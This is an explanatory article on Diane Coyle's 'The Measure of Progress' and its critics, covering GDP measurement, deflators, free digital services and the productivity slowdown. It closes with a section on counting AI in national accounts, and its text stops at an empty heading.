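# Diane Coyle's "The Measure of Progress" (2025) on rethinking economic statistics

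## The book's argument and the accounts it criticises

Diane Coyle's *The Measure of Progress* (2025) examines how well economic statistics still describe the economies of rich countries. It mainly criticises gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Governments compile GDP under the System of National Accounts (SNA), a body of international rules with roots in the 1940s. Coyle, the Bennett Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, began research on economic measurement in about 2012. She asks whether things are getting better, and for whom. Few economists would claim that GDP answers that question, but Coyle also argues that GDP has become a poor guide to market production, which is all its designers meant it to measure.

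Coyle makes her argument in nine chapters. In the first, "Political Arithmetick", she argues for replacing the present framework, and the second covers the puzzle of slow productivity growth. The next four cover changes in the economy: manufacturers that earn their money from services, work that has moved from firms to their customers, free digital products, and production that crosses borders. The seventh, on value, is mostly about prices. In the last two, on wealth and on a new framework, she proposes measuring a country's comprehensive wealth and how its people use their time.

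### From wheat and cars to GDP

Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, explains GDP by imagining an economy that produces only wheat and cars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1,000 bushels at $5 = $5,000 | 1,100 bushels at $6 = $6,600 |
| Cars | 10 at $2,000 = $20,000 | 12 at $2,100 = $25,200 |
| GDP at each year's own prices | $25,000 | $31,800 |
| GDP at year 1 prices | $25,000 | $29,500 |

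Multiplying the quantity of each final product by its market price and adding up the results gives GDP, which rises by 27 per cent. Only final products count because the price of a car already includes the steel in it. Part of the rise in GDP comes from higher prices for wheat and cars. Valuing the second year's output at the first year's prices removes that part and leaves growth of 18 per cent in volume, or "real" GDP. The second year's output is worth $31,800 at its own prices and $29,500 at the first year's, so prices rose by about 7.8 per cent. Statisticians usually work in the opposite direction. They know roughly what people spent, and they divide that by an estimated price index, called a deflator, to get volume.

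An error in the deflator therefore becomes an error in growth. Suppose that the second year's cars are 5 per cent better than the first year's. A buyer who pays $2,100 is then getting the equivalent of 1.05 old cars at the old price, so car prices have not risen and real GDP has grown by almost 23 per cent. The adjustment changes measured growth without changing what anyone spent. Much of Coyle's book concerns such adjustments in industries where quality is far harder to judge than it is for cars.

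Productivity statistics start from the same volume figure. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after subtracting growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in labour) − (capital share × growth in capital)

If output grows by 3 per cent, hours by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent, and labour earns 70 per cent of income, then labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent and TFP by 1.1 per cent. The International Productivity Monitor's *Editors' Overview* gives the official growth rates for American private business outside farming between 1990 and 2023 as 1.6 per cent a year for labour productivity and 0.9 per cent for TFP. TFP is a remainder, so any mistake in measuring output, hours or capital ends up in it, though economists often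 read it as technical progress. The pioneers of the method found its size embarrassing, as Zvi Griliches (1998) recounts in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, and one of them called it "a measure of our ignorance".

### The production boundary and imputation

Goods such as wheat and cars have buyers and prices, but for everything else the SNA needs a production boundary, which separates activities that count as production in GDP from those that do not. Most unpaid work at home falls outside it. One of Coyle's examples, which Andrew Leigh (2025) repeats in *Are we counting what really counts?*, is a person who marries their paid cleaner, which increases happiness but reduces GDP. The usual rationale for excluding such work, according to the Government of Canada (2020), is that market prices value things objectively and democratically, because people vote for what they want with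 their spending.

Where no market transaction exists, however, statisticians often estimate a value, called an imputation. They add to GDP the rent that owner-occupiers would pay if they rented their homes. They also impute much of what banks produce. A bank charges many customers no fee and instead earns money from the gap between the interest it collects and the interest it pays, so statisticians infer the value of its services from that gap. Such methods can give misleading results. Lenders widen the gap when they fear default, and the increase can then be counted as extra service. David Goodhart notes in The Critic's *Why GDP is no longer FFP (fit for purpose)* (2025) that British finance made its largest ever measured contribution to GDP in 2008, while banks were failing.

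Kate Barker (2025), in a review also titled *The Measure of Progress*, highlights Coyle's observation that more than 60 per cent of UK GDP is already non-market or imputed. Barker says most of this is general government, rents and bank services, but she gives no finer breakdown. Because the figure combines non-market output with imputed values, it does not measure how much of GDP is guesswork. A nurse's salary in a public hospital, for example, is an actual payment, even though the care has no market price. The figure does weaken the claim that GDP is especially solid because it rests on market prices, which critics of Coyle's alternatives tend to rely on.

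### The case for a new framework

Coyle's central argument runs in four steps:

1. Economists and statisticians designed the national accounts in the 1930s and 1940s for an economy of countable goods.
2. The countable part has since shrunk, from about half of the economy in 1947 to under a quarter in 2019.
3. Revisions to the accounts have been too small to keep up.
4. So economic statistics need a new framework, with different categories and definitions.

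In the Depression, governments wanted to know what was happening to their economies, and Simon Kuznets in the United States and Colin Clark in Britain began to assemble aggregate figures. Keynesian economics, in which governments manage total demand to keep people in work, made such figures indispensable, as the OECD explains. According to Dale Jorgenson's *Production and Welfare* (2018), American officials revived their estimates of national output in 1942 to help the war effort, and in 1947 gave them their present double-entry form, in which output balances expenditure. Kuznets also wanted a measure of welfare, but did not get one. In *The Measure of the Wealth of Nations*, an excerpt in Skeptic that she adapted from the book, Coyle describes the period as one in which physical capital was scarce, natural resources seemed unlimited and manufacturing led the economy.

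The claim about shrinkage goes back to Griliches, who used his 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association to ask why economists could not explain the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s. He imagined a scale of measurability with wheat at one end and lawyers' services at the other, and drew a rough line across it. Agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities went on the "reasonably measurable" side. Construction, trade, finance, government and other services went on the other. The measurable industries produced 48.7 per cent of American output in 1947 and 30.9 per cent in 1990. Manufacturing fell over those years from 28 to 18 per cent of the total and agriculture from 9 to 2 per cent, while finance, insurance and property rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Coyle carries the series on to 2019 and arrives at less than a quarter, "or more likely only about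 a fifth". (Goodhart credits Griliches with the finding that 80 per cent of a modern economy is hard to measure. Griliches stopped at 1990, with 69 per cent.)

These shares are good evidence that the mix of industries has changed, but weaker evidence about the quality of the statistics, because Griliches sorted whole industries by judgement and did not estimate the error in any of them. The industries he classed as measurable also had serious problems. Until 1986 the American accounts treated computer prices as constant. The switch to a quality-adjusted index, which fell by about 15 per cent a year, accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. The episode supports Coyle's case by showing that a deflator can be badly wrong for decades, even in a sector that makes physical objects. But it also gives her opponents some support, since officials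 fixed the fault within the existing framework, and Griliches, who saw the same shrinking share as Coyle does, responded mainly by calling for more work on observation and measurement.

### Have the accounts kept up?

Paul Schreyer, who was Chief Statistician of the OECD from 2020 to 2024 and is now at the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence in London, discusses the book in a review article for the International Productivity Monitor. He fully supports Coyle's view that GDP is not a reliable measure of social progress and agrees with her list of measurement problems, but he does not accept what she infers from them. He argues that calling the SNA a conceptual framework from the 1940s overlooks the "tremendous development" of economic statistics since then.

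He is right at least that the rules have changed. The 1968 revision added balance sheets and input-output accounts, which trace what industries buy from one another, and Statistics Canada's *User Guide* describes the 1993 version as a major advance. Another overhaul followed in 2008. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission unanimously approved the latest version, which Klyuev and Tebrake, writing for the International Monetary Fund, count as the sixth. It goes further than its predecessors on digital products, intangible assets and global production, and sets out an agreed standard for measuring unpaid household services. Schreyer's *Rethinking economic measurement*, a shorter version of his review, adds that it builds information on distribution into the accounts for the first time. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommended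 that member states consider it the international standard.

In the Technology Policy Institute's interview *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025), Coyle called the changes "very incremental" and said she had hoped for much more on intangibles, meaning assets such as data, patents and ways of organising a firm. Rebecca Riley, the director of Schreyer's research centre, wrote in the IMF's *It’s Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (2025) that firms in many advanced economies invest at least as much in intangibles as in buildings and factories. Coyle also complained that statisticians are only now producing broad-brush figures on which countries add the value in a global supply chain.

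The slow pace of revision also supports Coyle's case. The previous rules date from 2008, when smartphone apps had barely appeared, and the target dates for implementing the new ones are 2029 and 2030. Even those dates are only guidelines, according to minutes from the UN Statistics Division. More than twenty years will therefore separate the 2008 rules from the figures that follow the new ones. Schreyer fairly replies that global agreement on a new standard, with continuity for users, was no small achievement, but this only explains the delay.

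The accounts have evolved, though slowly, and Coyle's case for replacing them is weaker. Several of her complaints in the interview are that agencies are short of funds and firms no longer answer surveys, and a new framework would fix neither problem. To justify replacing the accounts, she needs to show that the categories themselves are at fault and that different ones would do better. Schreyer rejects the second claim outright, arguing that the same measurement problems would recur in a worse form under comprehensive wealth.

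Schreyer also defends the standard model of production, in which labour and capital go in and output comes out. Coyle wants to abandon this model, arguing that it directs attention to new gadgets and is unlikely to capture better ways of organising work. Schreyer answers that a better process yields more output from the same inputs, which is what TFP measures. He is right in principle, but TFP can only capture the improvement if statisticians have measured the output, and he acknowledges that for many public services they still count staff hours instead.

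Coyle and Schreyer also have a more technical dispute about real GDP. Many agencies regularly update their price weights and link the results together, so the volumes of components such as wheat and cars no longer sum exactly to the volume of GDP. Coyle concludes that the SNA provides no accounting framework in real terms. Schreyer's position is more convincing, because people use real GDP to study growth rates, the weights behind those rates come from current-price values that do add up, and an accounting framework is much more than additive totals.

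Schreyer also claims that GDP remains a good tool for following macroeconomic trends, market incomes and the sectors that drive activity. Coyle partly agrees. She told the Technology Policy Institute that GDP still correlates with jobs and incomes, but more weakly than it did a decade ago. Neither she nor Schreyer, in his review, estimates how much the correlation has weakened. Part of the trouble may be which number people quote. In a brief on going beyond GDP, the IPSP (2026) points out that household income and consumption are already in the accounts and correspond closely to households' economic welfare, yet economists and the media use them far less than GDP per head. That is an argument for making better use of the existing accounts, which would cost almost nothing.

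Coyle's position used to be nearer to Schreyer's. Her 2014 book, *GDP: A Brief but Affectionate History*, stressed that GDP measures production and not welfare, and an extract, *The challenges for GDP now and in the future*, gives three reasons why economists might eventually need a different measure. By 2025 she is much harsher, calling GDP "a distorting lens, or even a set of blinkers". Asked in the interview what had changed, she cited the growing weight of intangibles and her disappointment with the new SNA. She also writes that the more research she does, the less certain she is that anyone knows anything solid about today's economy. That goes too far even for her own argument, which depends on the accounts to show that the measurable industries have shrunk.

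### How reviewers judged the book

Reviewers with a professional interest in the subject mostly admired the book. Barker thinks every member of the Society of Professional Economists should read it, and Schreyer, despite his disagreement, calls the style excellent and "non-technical unless truly necessary". Others found it harder to follow. Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, could not tell who the intended reader was, because Coyle explains famous lines from Keynes and a page later prints unexplained algebra. He also counted nearly one citation in ten to her own work and wondered why the book includes a photograph from a Harvard picnic in 1982. Goodhart thought the book important but said he did not fully understand her proposal, and would have preferred something politicians could grasp, like the 2014 book. Kirkus Reviews' *The Measure of Progress* calls the book "a slog for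 noneconomists" but revelatory for anyone who follows the numbers.

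## What GDP misses in the digital economy

Coyle's case for new economic categories depends largely on examples from the digital economy. Some involve errors that statisticians could correct with better data and methods. Others concern benefits and work that GDP's rules deliberately exclude, so more data would not add them.

### Telecoms prices

Data use in the United Kingdom grew by nearly 2,300 per cent between 2010 and 2017, but official figures show the telecoms industry's real value added falling by 8 per cent between 2010 and 2016. Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output*, blame most of the mismatch on the deflator, a price index that had been flat for years. Coyle told the Technology Policy Institute that telecoms engineers had called the index nonsense. The alternative deflators she and her co-authors tried showed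 prices falling by 40 to 90 per cent.

If customers keep spending the same amount while prices fall by 40 per cent, real output rises by two thirds, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.67. If prices fall by 90 per cent, real output rises tenfold.

The range is so wide because the index has to combine calls, texts and data, whose prices change at very different rates. Suppose a company earns half its revenue from calls and half from data, and call prices stay the same while data prices fall by 90 per cent. Weighting the two services by revenue gives an overall fall of 45 per cent. If data makes up 97 per cent of the bytes crossing the network, weighting by bytes instead gives a fall of 87 per cent.

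In *Telecoms Deflators* (2020), Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues apply both kinds of weight to British figures. They also divide the revenue from line rental between calls and broadband. The old index treated line rental as a separate service and measured its volume by the number of subscribers, so that part of output did not grow when a household downloaded a hundred times more data over the same line.

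| Method | Change in price, 2010–17 | Real output in 2017 if spending is constant (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | +3% | 97 |
| Old method with broadband and mobile data added | −37% | 159 |
| Line rental divided by revenue | −58% | 238 |
| Line rental divided by bytes | −64% | 278 |
| Line rental and mobile bundles divided by bytes | −84% | 625 |
| Average price per byte | −96% | 2,500 |

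Revenue weights partly reflect old pricing habits, because companies charge far more per byte for a text than for a WhatsApp message. Byte weights treat every byte as equally valuable, although a text takes 140 bytes and a minute of conversation about 480,000. When the team applied byte weights to mobile bundles, the results implied that the whole industry earned about £60,000 from texts inside bundles in 2017, although it earned £642 million from texts outside them. Video makes up two thirds of internet traffic, according to a figure Leigh repeats from the book, so an average price per byte is largely the price of watching video.

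The team preferred the method that gives a 64 per cent fall. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) chose the more cautious version, which uses revenue weights and gives a 58 per cent fall, and introduced it in 2021.

Coyle says that the work on telecoms prices added 0.2 percentage points to annual GDP growth. *Enhancing UK telecoms price statistics* (2026), a note from the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, gives the same estimate and puts growth in 2018–19 at 1.5 per cent instead of 1.3. An effect of that size is possible. If spending is constant, a price fall of 58 per cent over seven years raises real output by about 13 per cent a year, so an industry that accounted for 1.5 per cent of GDP would add 0.2 points. But businesses buy some of that output, and statisticians subtract it as an input to what those businesses produce. The ONS (2021) reported that all its revisions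 that year together raised average growth for 2010–19 to 2.0 per cent, from a previous figure it gives as both 1.8 and 1.9. It attributed most of the change in real GDP to a more detailed reconciliation of supply and demand. Unless other revisions pulled growth down, 0.2 points a year from telecoms alone looks too high.

Even with better weights, statisticians must still decide how to adjust for quality. In theory a deflator should use the effective price, p/z, where p is the price and z is a multiplier for quality. If better compression lets one byte carry what two used to, z doubles and the effective price halves. Statisticians cannot observe z directly, so they sometimes estimate it from what buyers pay for features such as speed, but broadband companies may advertise the same speed for years while the actual speed improves. Abdirahman and colleagues also cite a thought experiment by the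 economist Angus Deaton, in which every product improves by the same proportion. Everyone would be better off, but statisticians could not detect the improvement from what people spend.

### Prices in hours of work

Coyle calculates how long the typical British worker had to work to buy various products in 1990 and 2019 by dividing each price by hourly pay. Econlib reports that the hours needed to buy a refrigerator halved between those years, while those for a cinema ticket tripled. Leigh adds that a vacuum cleaner took half as many hours and beef twice as many.

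Coyle uses such comparisons to question the assumption, built into price indices, that goods substitute for one another. When beef becomes more expensive, a shopper can switch to chicken and lose less than the price rise suggests. But as Coyle told the Technology Policy Institute, nobody can replace meat with a Netflix subscription. A household that spent ten hours' pay a month on beef and two on appliances in 1990 would need 21 hours' pay for the same purchases in 2019. A household that spent ten hours' pay on appliances and two on beef would need only nine. Barker notes that more expensive goods may also be better ones, which does little to help people on low incomes if the cheaper version has disappeared.

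Four products cannot show whether living standards rose or fell overall. The Centre for Independent Studies' *Hours, Not Dollars* applies the same arithmetic to the whole American consumer basket. Over a period when prices rose by 89.9 per cent and wages by 127.4 per cent, the working time needed to buy the basket fell by 16.5 per cent. Coyle's table makes a better case for separate price indices for different income groups, which she supports and which statisticians could produce without replacing the national accounts.

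### What free services are worth

A free service has no sales revenue to adjust for price changes. Advertisers often pay for it, but their spending is a poor measure of what users gain. Some economists therefore ask people how much money they would accept to give the service up. The answers are meant to measure consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

In *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, Coyle and Nguyen (2023) asked representative samples of British internet users how much money they would want in return for going without various products for a year. They ran the survey in February 2020, May 2020 and February 2021, with 10,000 people in each of the two larger rounds. The median respondent wanted about £150 to give up Facebook, £1,500 for online banking and £3,500 for personal email. The answers changed in plausible ways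 during the first lockdown. For example, the average value people placed on online grocery shopping rose by about half in ten weeks, while the value they placed on cinemas fell.

Leigh objects that another study puts the value of Facebook almost ten times higher. He does not name it, but *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) fits the description. It reports auctions in which Americans bid for payment to close their Facebook accounts, and the lowest bidder received the second-lowest bid. A few people asked for very large sums, so the mean bid for a full year ranged from $1,139 to $2,076 across three groups, while the median was only $100 to $200. Coyle and Nguyen's mean was also high, about £2,200. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from comparing a median with a mean, and the two studies roughly agree. A national total depends on the mean, and so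 on a minority who state extreme values.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Cass Sunstein reports in *How much would you pay to use Facebook?* that the median respondent would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but would want $59 to stop. He thinks many people answered $1 in protest at being asked to pay for something they had always used for free. He also doubts that the $59 reveals much about Facebook's effect on their lives.

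Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, wants to build such values into a regular statistic called GDP-B, where B stands for benefits. Coyle sits on the project's advisory committee. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, adds an imputed income from free goods to ordinary market income:

GDP-B growth = (market income + value of free goods, this period) ÷ (market income + value of free goods, last period)

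He then adjusts the result for inflation. If market income stays at 100 and a new free service is worth 2, GDP-B grows by 2 per cent while GDP does not grow. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When readers switch from a printed encyclopedia to Wikipedia, sales and GDP fall, but readers gain.

To value a digital service, Brynjolfsson's team asks people to choose between keeping it and taking a sum of money, and carries out some of the choices. The median American user wanted about $38 to give up Facebook for a month. Including Facebook raises annual growth between 2003 and 2017 by about 0.05 percentage points. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 0.05 to 0.11 points for Facebook and about 0.63 for improvements in smartphones. In more recent, preliminary work, Brynjolfsson puts the surplus from 24 categories of digital product at $900 a month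 per person, about 18 per cent of average American income.

Coyle objects that GDP-B has no time constraint. Income limits people's total spending on the things they buy. Free services compete for hours instead, but the surveys let people place high values on more services than they could use in a day. Coyle and Nguyen also point out that the answers can be inconsistent. In an earlier American study by Brynjolfsson's team, users wanted about $37 to give up Facebook for a month, or $444 over a year, but only $322 to give up all social media for a year.

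The objection does not prove that the $900 is too high. Someone who can switch between Facebook and Instagram may ask little to give up either one but a great deal to give up both. Adding up the separate answers would then understate their total value. Brynjolfsson allows for substitution within a category, such as between two map services, but not between categories such as social media and news. Weighting each service by the time people spend on it would not help much, because people value online banking highly but use it only for minutes.

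Leigh makes the more basic objection that it would be too hasty to add the value of free services to GDP, citing randomised trials in which people who restricted their use of social media became happier. In one trial that Coyle and Nguyen describe, four weeks without Facebook improved people's well-being and reduced their demand for it afterwards. If a month away changes how much money people would accept to give up Facebook, the amount they gave beforehand is a poor measure of its benefit. Coyle and Nguyen also mention a study that found no effect on well-being, so the evidence is mixed. The objection matters for GDP-B because Brynjolfsson presents it as a measure of welfare, whereas ordinary GDP includes cigarettes at their market price without implying that smoking is good for anyone. Brynjolfsson acknowledges the problem and has begun to classify the hidden costs of free services, but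 has not yet subtracted them.

### Online banking and the customer's own labour

When a bank clerk pays a bill for a customer, the clerk's work counts as production. If the customer pays it on a phone at home instead, the work is unpaid and falls outside the production boundary. The bank then needs fewer staff to serve the same customers, so its measured productivity rises. Schreyer agrees with Coyle that this can create an illusion of efficiency.

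Suppose that ten clerks at a bank handle 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day, and that customers then start doing 600 of these themselves. The bank now needs only four clerks to process the same number of payments, so its output per worker rises from 100 payments a day to 250, and it saves 48 hours of paid work. But if each customer spends five minutes on a payment, the public takes on 50 hours of unpaid work, and the payments require two more hours of labour in total than before.

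That calculation leaves out the time customers spent travelling to the branch and queuing. If this took each customer 15 minutes, the change saves the public 100 hours a day, even after subtracting the time they now spend on the phone. Official productivity figures omit this saving and also overstate the bank's achievement. Coyle and Nguyen's median respondent wanted £1,500 to give up online banking, even though customers can make the same payments at a branch, which suggests that the gain is large. It is less clear whether shoppers gain from supermarket self-checkouts, another of Coyle's examples, because they still make the trip and now scan the goods as well.

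Work has also moved from the home into the market. According to The Critic, about a quarter of British women had full-time paid jobs in the late 1950s, and more than 70 per cent did four decades later. Statisticians added these women's paid output to GDP but did not subtract the unpaid cooking and care that households now bought or went without. GDP therefore overstated growth in those decades, which makes the recent slowdown look worse by comparison.

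### Production across borders

Many companies that people think of as manufacturers own no factories. Apple designs, brands and sells the iPhone but makes no part of it, and the components come from at least 43 countries. Such companies can also earn much of their income from services, which makes them hard to classify. Barker asks whether a government that wants to support manufacturing knows what counts as manufacturing.

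If Apple sells a phone to a Japanese shop for $800 and pays $300 for parts and assembly abroad, the other $500 pays mostly for design, software and the brand. Customs officers see a finished phone travel from India to Japan, but no shipment from the United States corresponds to the $500. Whether that money belongs in American GDP depends on which part of Apple owns the designs. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns them, much of the $500 can appear as production there, even if all the engineers work in California.

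Services and data are even harder to track. Leigh mentions Indian firms that prepare construction drawings and Kenyan workers who moderate social media for foreign companies. Those firms at least send invoices, but when a British user gives personal data to an American platform in exchange for free email, the user exports data and imports an email service without any money crossing the border or any price to record.

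Coyle argues that cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power over the internet, can reduce GDP. When a firm buys £100 of servers, statisticians count the purchase as investment, which is part of final output. If the firm rents from a cloud provider instead, the rent is a business cost and, like the steel in a car, does not count separately. The provider has to buy servers too, but it shares them among many customers and may need only £40 worth. In a country that makes its own servers, GDP falls by £60 at first, although the firm does just as much computing. The country really is producing fewer servers, so the accounts are not exactly wrong, and GDP will recover if the freed workers make something else. But the fall in investment, which would normally be a bad sign, here results from using servers more efficiently.

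Statisticians have started to address the problem of supply chains, and the ONS (2023) introduced new methods for estimating their effect on British GDP. Better records would mostly help determine which country produced what. They would help less in explaining why productivity growth slowed in so many rich countries at once, because attributing Apple's $500 to a different country doesn't change the world total.

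### Is the productivity slowdown real?

When the Technology Policy Institute asked Coyle whether measurement problems explain the productivity slowdown, she answered "yes and no". She thinks that many of the problems in her book distort the figures, but that ageing populations and unequal incomes are probably also holding productivity back. In the book she suggests that overstated deflators may explain part of the slowdown, and also calls it "a real phenomenon, not a statistical artefact". John Tamny quotes that line with disbelief in his review for RealClearMarkets.

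Tamny asks how someone who distrusts economic statistics can be so confident about this one. He offers two examples as evidence to the contrary, but neither shows much about productivity. Kylie Jenner built a cosmetics company worth a fortune with seven full-time and five part-time employees, but it outsourced its packaging, sales and deliveries, so other firms employed many of the people who did its work. Tamny also notes that $100 invested in large American companies at the start of the century had grown to $595. Share prices depend on expected profits, however, and these can rise without any increase in output per hour if companies keep a larger share of income or earn more abroad.

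He is right to ask about consistency, because an error that lowers measured growth by the same amount every year cannot cause a slowdown. The error has to get bigger, and the British revisions of 2021 give some idea of how much it did. The ONS cut average GDP growth for 1998–2007 from 2.9 to 2.7 per cent and raised it for 2010–19 to 2.0. The gap between the two periods shrank from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.7, so roughly a third of the slowdown in GDP growth disappeared. The productivity slowdown also became smaller but did not go away, according to the Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *Decade of productivity figures revised by Office for National Statistics*.

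Coyle stresses that deflators outside telecoms may be wrong too. But she and her colleagues studied telecoms because its mismatch was glaring, and few other industries are likely to need as large a correction.

Free services could close more of the gap, though only for a measure of welfare. The Critic cites a Dutch estimate that counting them properly would add 3.4 per cent to GDP, or a little over 0.2 points a year if spread over 15 years. Brynjolfsson's 0.63 points for smartphones would almost cover the remaining British gap, if an American estimate of consumer surplus could stand in for British output. But earlier inventions also brought benefits that never appeared in GDP. Coyle says economists underrated the washing machine because it saved housewives time, not money. Anyone who adds the smartphone's uncounted benefits to recent growth must also add the washing machine's to growth in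 earlier decades, but nobody surveyed people then about how much money they would have accepted to give it up.

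## Measuring AI in the national accounts

None of the nine chapters of *The Measure of Progress* is about artificial intelligence. Coyle made her main argument about AI six months after the book came out, in *Making AI Count* (2025), a paper with her Cambridge colleague John Lourenze Poquiz. They trace AI from the data centres and workers that produce it, through the services people and firms use, to the changes it causes inside other businesses. They extend the book's treatment of free services and give time more weight than the book does. Most of the measurement problems they find existed before AI, but AI makes them worse.

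### Data centres, electricity and workers

Someone in Leeds may use a model that an American company trained in Texas and runs in Ireland. Coyle and Poquiz argue that such arrangements make it hard to assign investment and productive capacity to a country, or to judge how much a country's AI depends on foreign suppliers. They want more detailed trade statistics and multi-country input-output tables.

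Even domestic investment figures depend on definitions. Stan (2026) reports in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* that the ONS put British investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion in 2025, three times the figure under its old measure. On the new measure, investment fell by 4 per cent over the year.

Coyle and Poquiz suggest electricity as a rough indicator of AI use, because statisticians measure it well. They collect forecasts of how fast power demand from American data centres will grow up to 2030, which range from 7 to 18 per cent a year. But electricity is an input, and the amount of AI that each unit can power changes quickly. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate,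 a data centre with a constant power supply would do nine times as much work after two years.

The people who build AI are also hard to count, because official job categories do not separate them from other programmers and analysts. Some researchers instead search job advertisements for AI skills, but employers exaggerate what their jobs require. They sometimes ask for several programming languages when the work mostly involves spreadsheets.

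### AI as software and data as an asset

Under the 2025 SNA, statisticians should list AI on its own line within the total for computer software and record data as an asset, in a category that includes databases. They should value AI and data at market prices if a firm buys them and at cost if it produces them for its own use, according to Strassner's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*.

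Suppose a supermarket spends £6 million on staff to collect and clean its sales records, £2 million on outside services and £1 million on wear to its computers. With a £1 million mark-up for expected profit, the records enter the accounts as a £10 million asset. The supermarket uses them to train a model that saves it £5 million a year. Later it trains a better model on the same records and saves £20 million a year. The records have become far more valuable, but the cost of producing them is still £10 million.

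Coyle and Poquiz write that valuing the records by what they earn would also be circular, because the value of the data would depend on the value of the AI output it helps to produce. Economists calculating TFP would then subtract from output an input whose size they had estimated from that same output. Coyle and Poquiz propose experiments that vary the training data to see how much a model's performance changes. They also hope that data exchanges, which several countries are trying out, will eventually produce market prices.

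Carol Corrado, an economist known for her work on intangible capital, wrote the main reply to the paper, *Review of "Making AI Count"* (2025). She says this problem matters little for the national accounts. Firms use data for many purposes, and a country's total stock mixes old data with new, so changes in the usefulness of particular data sets tend to average out. This is a good answer if some data sets gain value while others lose it, but a weaker one if better models make nearly all data more valuable at the same time.

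The new rules are less useful for measuring AI that firms rent. A firm that pays monthly for a chatbot is buying a service, which the accounts treat as a running cost. When the drafters of the SNA consulted on their chapter about digitalisation, one respondent complained that the section on AI did not mention AI services. In response, the drafters proposed adding five words to a paragraph about cloud computing, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

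### Free use, bundled software and surveys

Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025, when OpenAI had an estimated 400 million weekly users and about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. They put the paying share at around 3 per cent, though 15.5 million is nearly 4 per cent of 400 million.

As with earlier free digital services, people who use AI for free add nothing to recorded household spending. Suppose 4 out of 100 users pay £20 a month, which adds £80 to household consumption. If each free user costs the company £2 to serve, including that cost brings the total to £272. Valuing the free accounts at the subscription price instead gives £2,000, which is surely too high, because the other 96 people have chosen not to pay £20. Coyle and Poquiz mention both methods, as well as surveys like those researchers have used for Facebook, but do not choose among them.

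AI also reaches many users through products they already had, such as Google Search and Microsoft 365. If a software subscription rises from £10 to £12 when the maker adds an AI assistant, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase pays for a better product. A subscriber who never uses the assistant is paying more for the same service. Such price rises already affect inflation figures. According to a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), American consumer prices for a category that includes audio, video and computing products rose by almost 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 per cent a year over the previous three years. More expensive software was one cause, and some companies may have been passing on the cost of AI features.

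Surveys of firms could show where AI is in use, but most have asked only whether a firm uses it. In the two British surveys that Coyle and Poquiz compare, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. A firm in which one person polishes emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its customer service over to AI. The wording of the question also affects the results. Goldschlag reports in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 per cent in November 2025, when the US Census Bureau stopped asking about use "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about use "in any business function".

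Governments have begun to collect data on firms' spending on AI. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers this spending, as well as how often firms use AI and what share of their staff use it. The US Census Bureau added a question about AI spending to the 2025 round of an annual survey, but by mid-2026 it had published results only for 2023.

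Even full records of spending on AI would miss changes in how production is organized. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Input-output tables from the Industrial Revolution, had anyone compiled them, would have shown rising purchases of steam engines and rising output of cotton. Statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see the factory system emerge.

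### When a better service reduces output

Some changes to business processes fit into the accounts easily. If an airline uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel, it produces the same flights from fewer inputs and its productivity rises. In other cases AI removes a transaction that used to count as output. Coyle and Poquiz use Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura's term "output-saving technical change" for improvements that leave people at least as well off with less measured production.

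Suppose 1,000 tenants a year each pay a solicitor £150 for a letter to their landlord, then switch to an AI service that writes an equally good letter for £10.

| | Before | After, if tenants keep the savings | After, if tenants spend the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitors' letters | £150,000 | £0 | £0 |
| AI letters | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Other purchases with the savings | £0 | £0 | £140,000 |
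| Measured output | £150,000 | £10,000 | £150,000 |
| Output if every letter counts as £150 | £150,000 | £150,000 | £290,000 |

At first, measured output falls by 93 per cent although every tenant still gets a letter. If the tenants then spend their savings and the solicitors find work producing what they buy, measured output returns to its old level. The accounts show no growth, but the tenants now have their letters and another £140,000 worth of goods.

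The last row shows that the deflator is part of the problem. If statisticians treated the two kinds of letter as one product, they would record a 93 per cent fall in its price and no fall in real output. In practice they would probably class one as a legal service and the other as software, and never compare their prices. If the AI service were free, even a perfect deflator would not help. Coyle and Poquiz accept that total output may eventually rise, and that the short-run gap reflects a known limit of GDP as a measure of welfare. Their example is therefore weaker evidence against GDP as a measure of production than it first appears.

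Public services are harder to measure because statisticians often value their output by what it costs to produce. If AI allows six council officers to process the applications that used to need ten, a cost-based measure shows output falling with the wage bill, so measured productivity does not change.

### Corrado's defence of the existing accounts

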